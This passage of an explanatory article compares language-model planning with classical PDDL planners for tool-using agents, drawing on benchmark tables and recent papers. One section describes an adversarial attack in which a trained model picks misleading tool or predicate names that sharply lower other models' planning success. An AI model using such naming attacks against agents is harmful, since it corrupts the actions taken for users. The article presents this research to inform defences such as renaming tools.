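Ordering calls is only part of the job, because the agent still has to understand the customer, choose the right items and follow the policy. Without a plan, Qwen Turbo solved about 10% of the tasks, so a gain of 13 points still left it failing most of them. These agents could also ignore the plan text, whereas CGAP rejects a call that doesn't fit its plan.

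Zhang and colleagues had the same model review the end of each conversation and reject results that looked incomplete. The review cost less than one cent per run and reduced the share of runs in which the system accepted a wrong result from 57% to 21%, but it also rejected 17% of the correct results. Like CGAP's verification, the review came too late to stop a wrong refund.

### Language models now rival planners

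The claim that language models can't plan was accurate for the models of 2023 but is now out of date. Many arguments for adding a planner start from that claim.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models the PDDL files of 360 newly generated problems from eight domains and had them write plans without any tools. Some problems had up to 477 blocks to stack. The validator VAL checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem. In a second round, random strings replaced every name in the files.

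| Model or planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 planning competition, and Intuit's assistant uses the LAMA planner. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, while a request to a tool-using agent rarely needs more than ten steps.

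Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu did well in different domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems in a domain about making sandwiches, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini recognized four of the eight domains even with random strings in place of the original names, so some of its success may come from similar problems in its training data. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems with the random strings than with the original names.

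Language models still use far more computing power than planners. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. But a tool-using agent already runs a language model, so having it also plan a three-call request may add little computation.

Smaller models still solve fewer planning problems than classical planners. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fast Downward three minutes for each of 102 block-stacking problems. Fast Downward solved 85.3% and Haiku solved 63.7%. When Haiku could try one action at a time in a simulator and see the resulting state, it solved 66.7% but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution.

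Having a model write PDDL for a planner, instead of planning by itself, also helps some models more than others. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), using a planner raised GPT-5 mini's average success from 76.6% to 91.6% and greatly improved GPT-5.4's, while Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% either way. A newer or larger model can therefore still benefit from a planner.

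### What happens when the names mislead

A planner treats `dispatch_order` and `xq17` alike, as long as each name is used consistently, but a language model also draws on what the words mean. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) measured the effect by renaming a growing share of the predicates in block-stacking problems without changing anything else. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model still attempted a plan every time, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

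Deliberately misleading names do more damage. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to find names that make other models fail. The tasks were described in plain language, and a symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed task was still solvable. These are the success rates in percent when the models wrote their plans in one attempt:

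| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Names chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| | o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| | o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Stack blocks | DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| | o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |

The drops of over 70% that Obadinma and Zhu report are the worst case. Random words usually cause much smaller drops. Both models are also older than the best ones in the comparison with classical planners, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when names were replaced with random strings. Nobody has published a test of the newest models on names chosen to mislead them.

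Tool names are usually descriptive, so most developers won't see losses like these. The exceptions are old internal APIs with cryptic or outdated names, and tools from outside providers, who can choose any names they like. Renaming the tools before planning may be a simple remedy. When Obadinma and Zhu had DeepSeek-R1 guess the ordinary meanings of the misleading names, it got most of them right, and it planned well once those meanings replaced the names.

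Adding a solver doesn't automatically help. In one tested method, the language model writes a formal version of the task, which a solver then works on. This method's success rate on the door task with DeepSeek-R1 fell from 98% to 3%. Names don't affect the solver, but they do affect the model that writes its input. In CGAP, ordinary code builds the actions from the catalog, so names can affect only the steps that interpret the request and carry out the plan.

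### A crutch or a guarantee

These results may mean that planners mainly help weaker models. The planner added 16.8 points to CGAP's ToolSandbox score with gpt-oss-20b but only 4.8 with GPT-5 mini, and much stronger models than GPT-5 mini now exist. The best of them also leave little room for improvement on some benchmarks. According to AnotherWrapper's model ranking *tau-bench Retail* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% in August 2026 on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, so a planner could add at most about 8 points. If the trend continues, a developer who spends three months writing specifications may find that the next model would have chosen the right order of calls without them.

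The other reading is that success rates are the wrong measure, because only a planner guarantees that its plans are valid. A model that is right 99% of the time doesn't indicate which 1% of its plans are wrong. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, checked model-written plans against PDDL descriptions that the models couldn't see. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold. The four models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, are old and weren't trained for long reasoning, so current models would do better.

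Their results on impossible tasks may be more lasting. The models recognized that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They made the opposite mistake, calling a solvable task impossible, only once in 1,440 attempts. In Göbel and colleagues' simulator, however, a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave up on six problems as unsolvable, though at least four of them had solutions. A complete search with a correct specification makes neither mistake.

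The second reading is stronger in principle, but a validator can provide much of the feasibility guarantee, because any plan that passes its check is feasible, whether a model or a planner wrote it. In CGAP's test of model-written plans, GPT-5 mini failed to produce a valid plan in only 4% of turns. A planner's search can also determine that no plan exists, find a shortest plan if the developer wants one, and give results that don't depend on how the tools are named.

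Both arrangements need the same specification, but the model may do better than the planner when the specification contains an error. If the developer forgets the delete effect of `dispatch_order`, the planner may apply the voucher before or after dispatching the order, but a language model trained on text about thousands of online shops will probably apply it first. Models rely on the ordinary meanings of names, which makes them vulnerable to bad names but can also help them make up for omissions that a planner has no way to detect.
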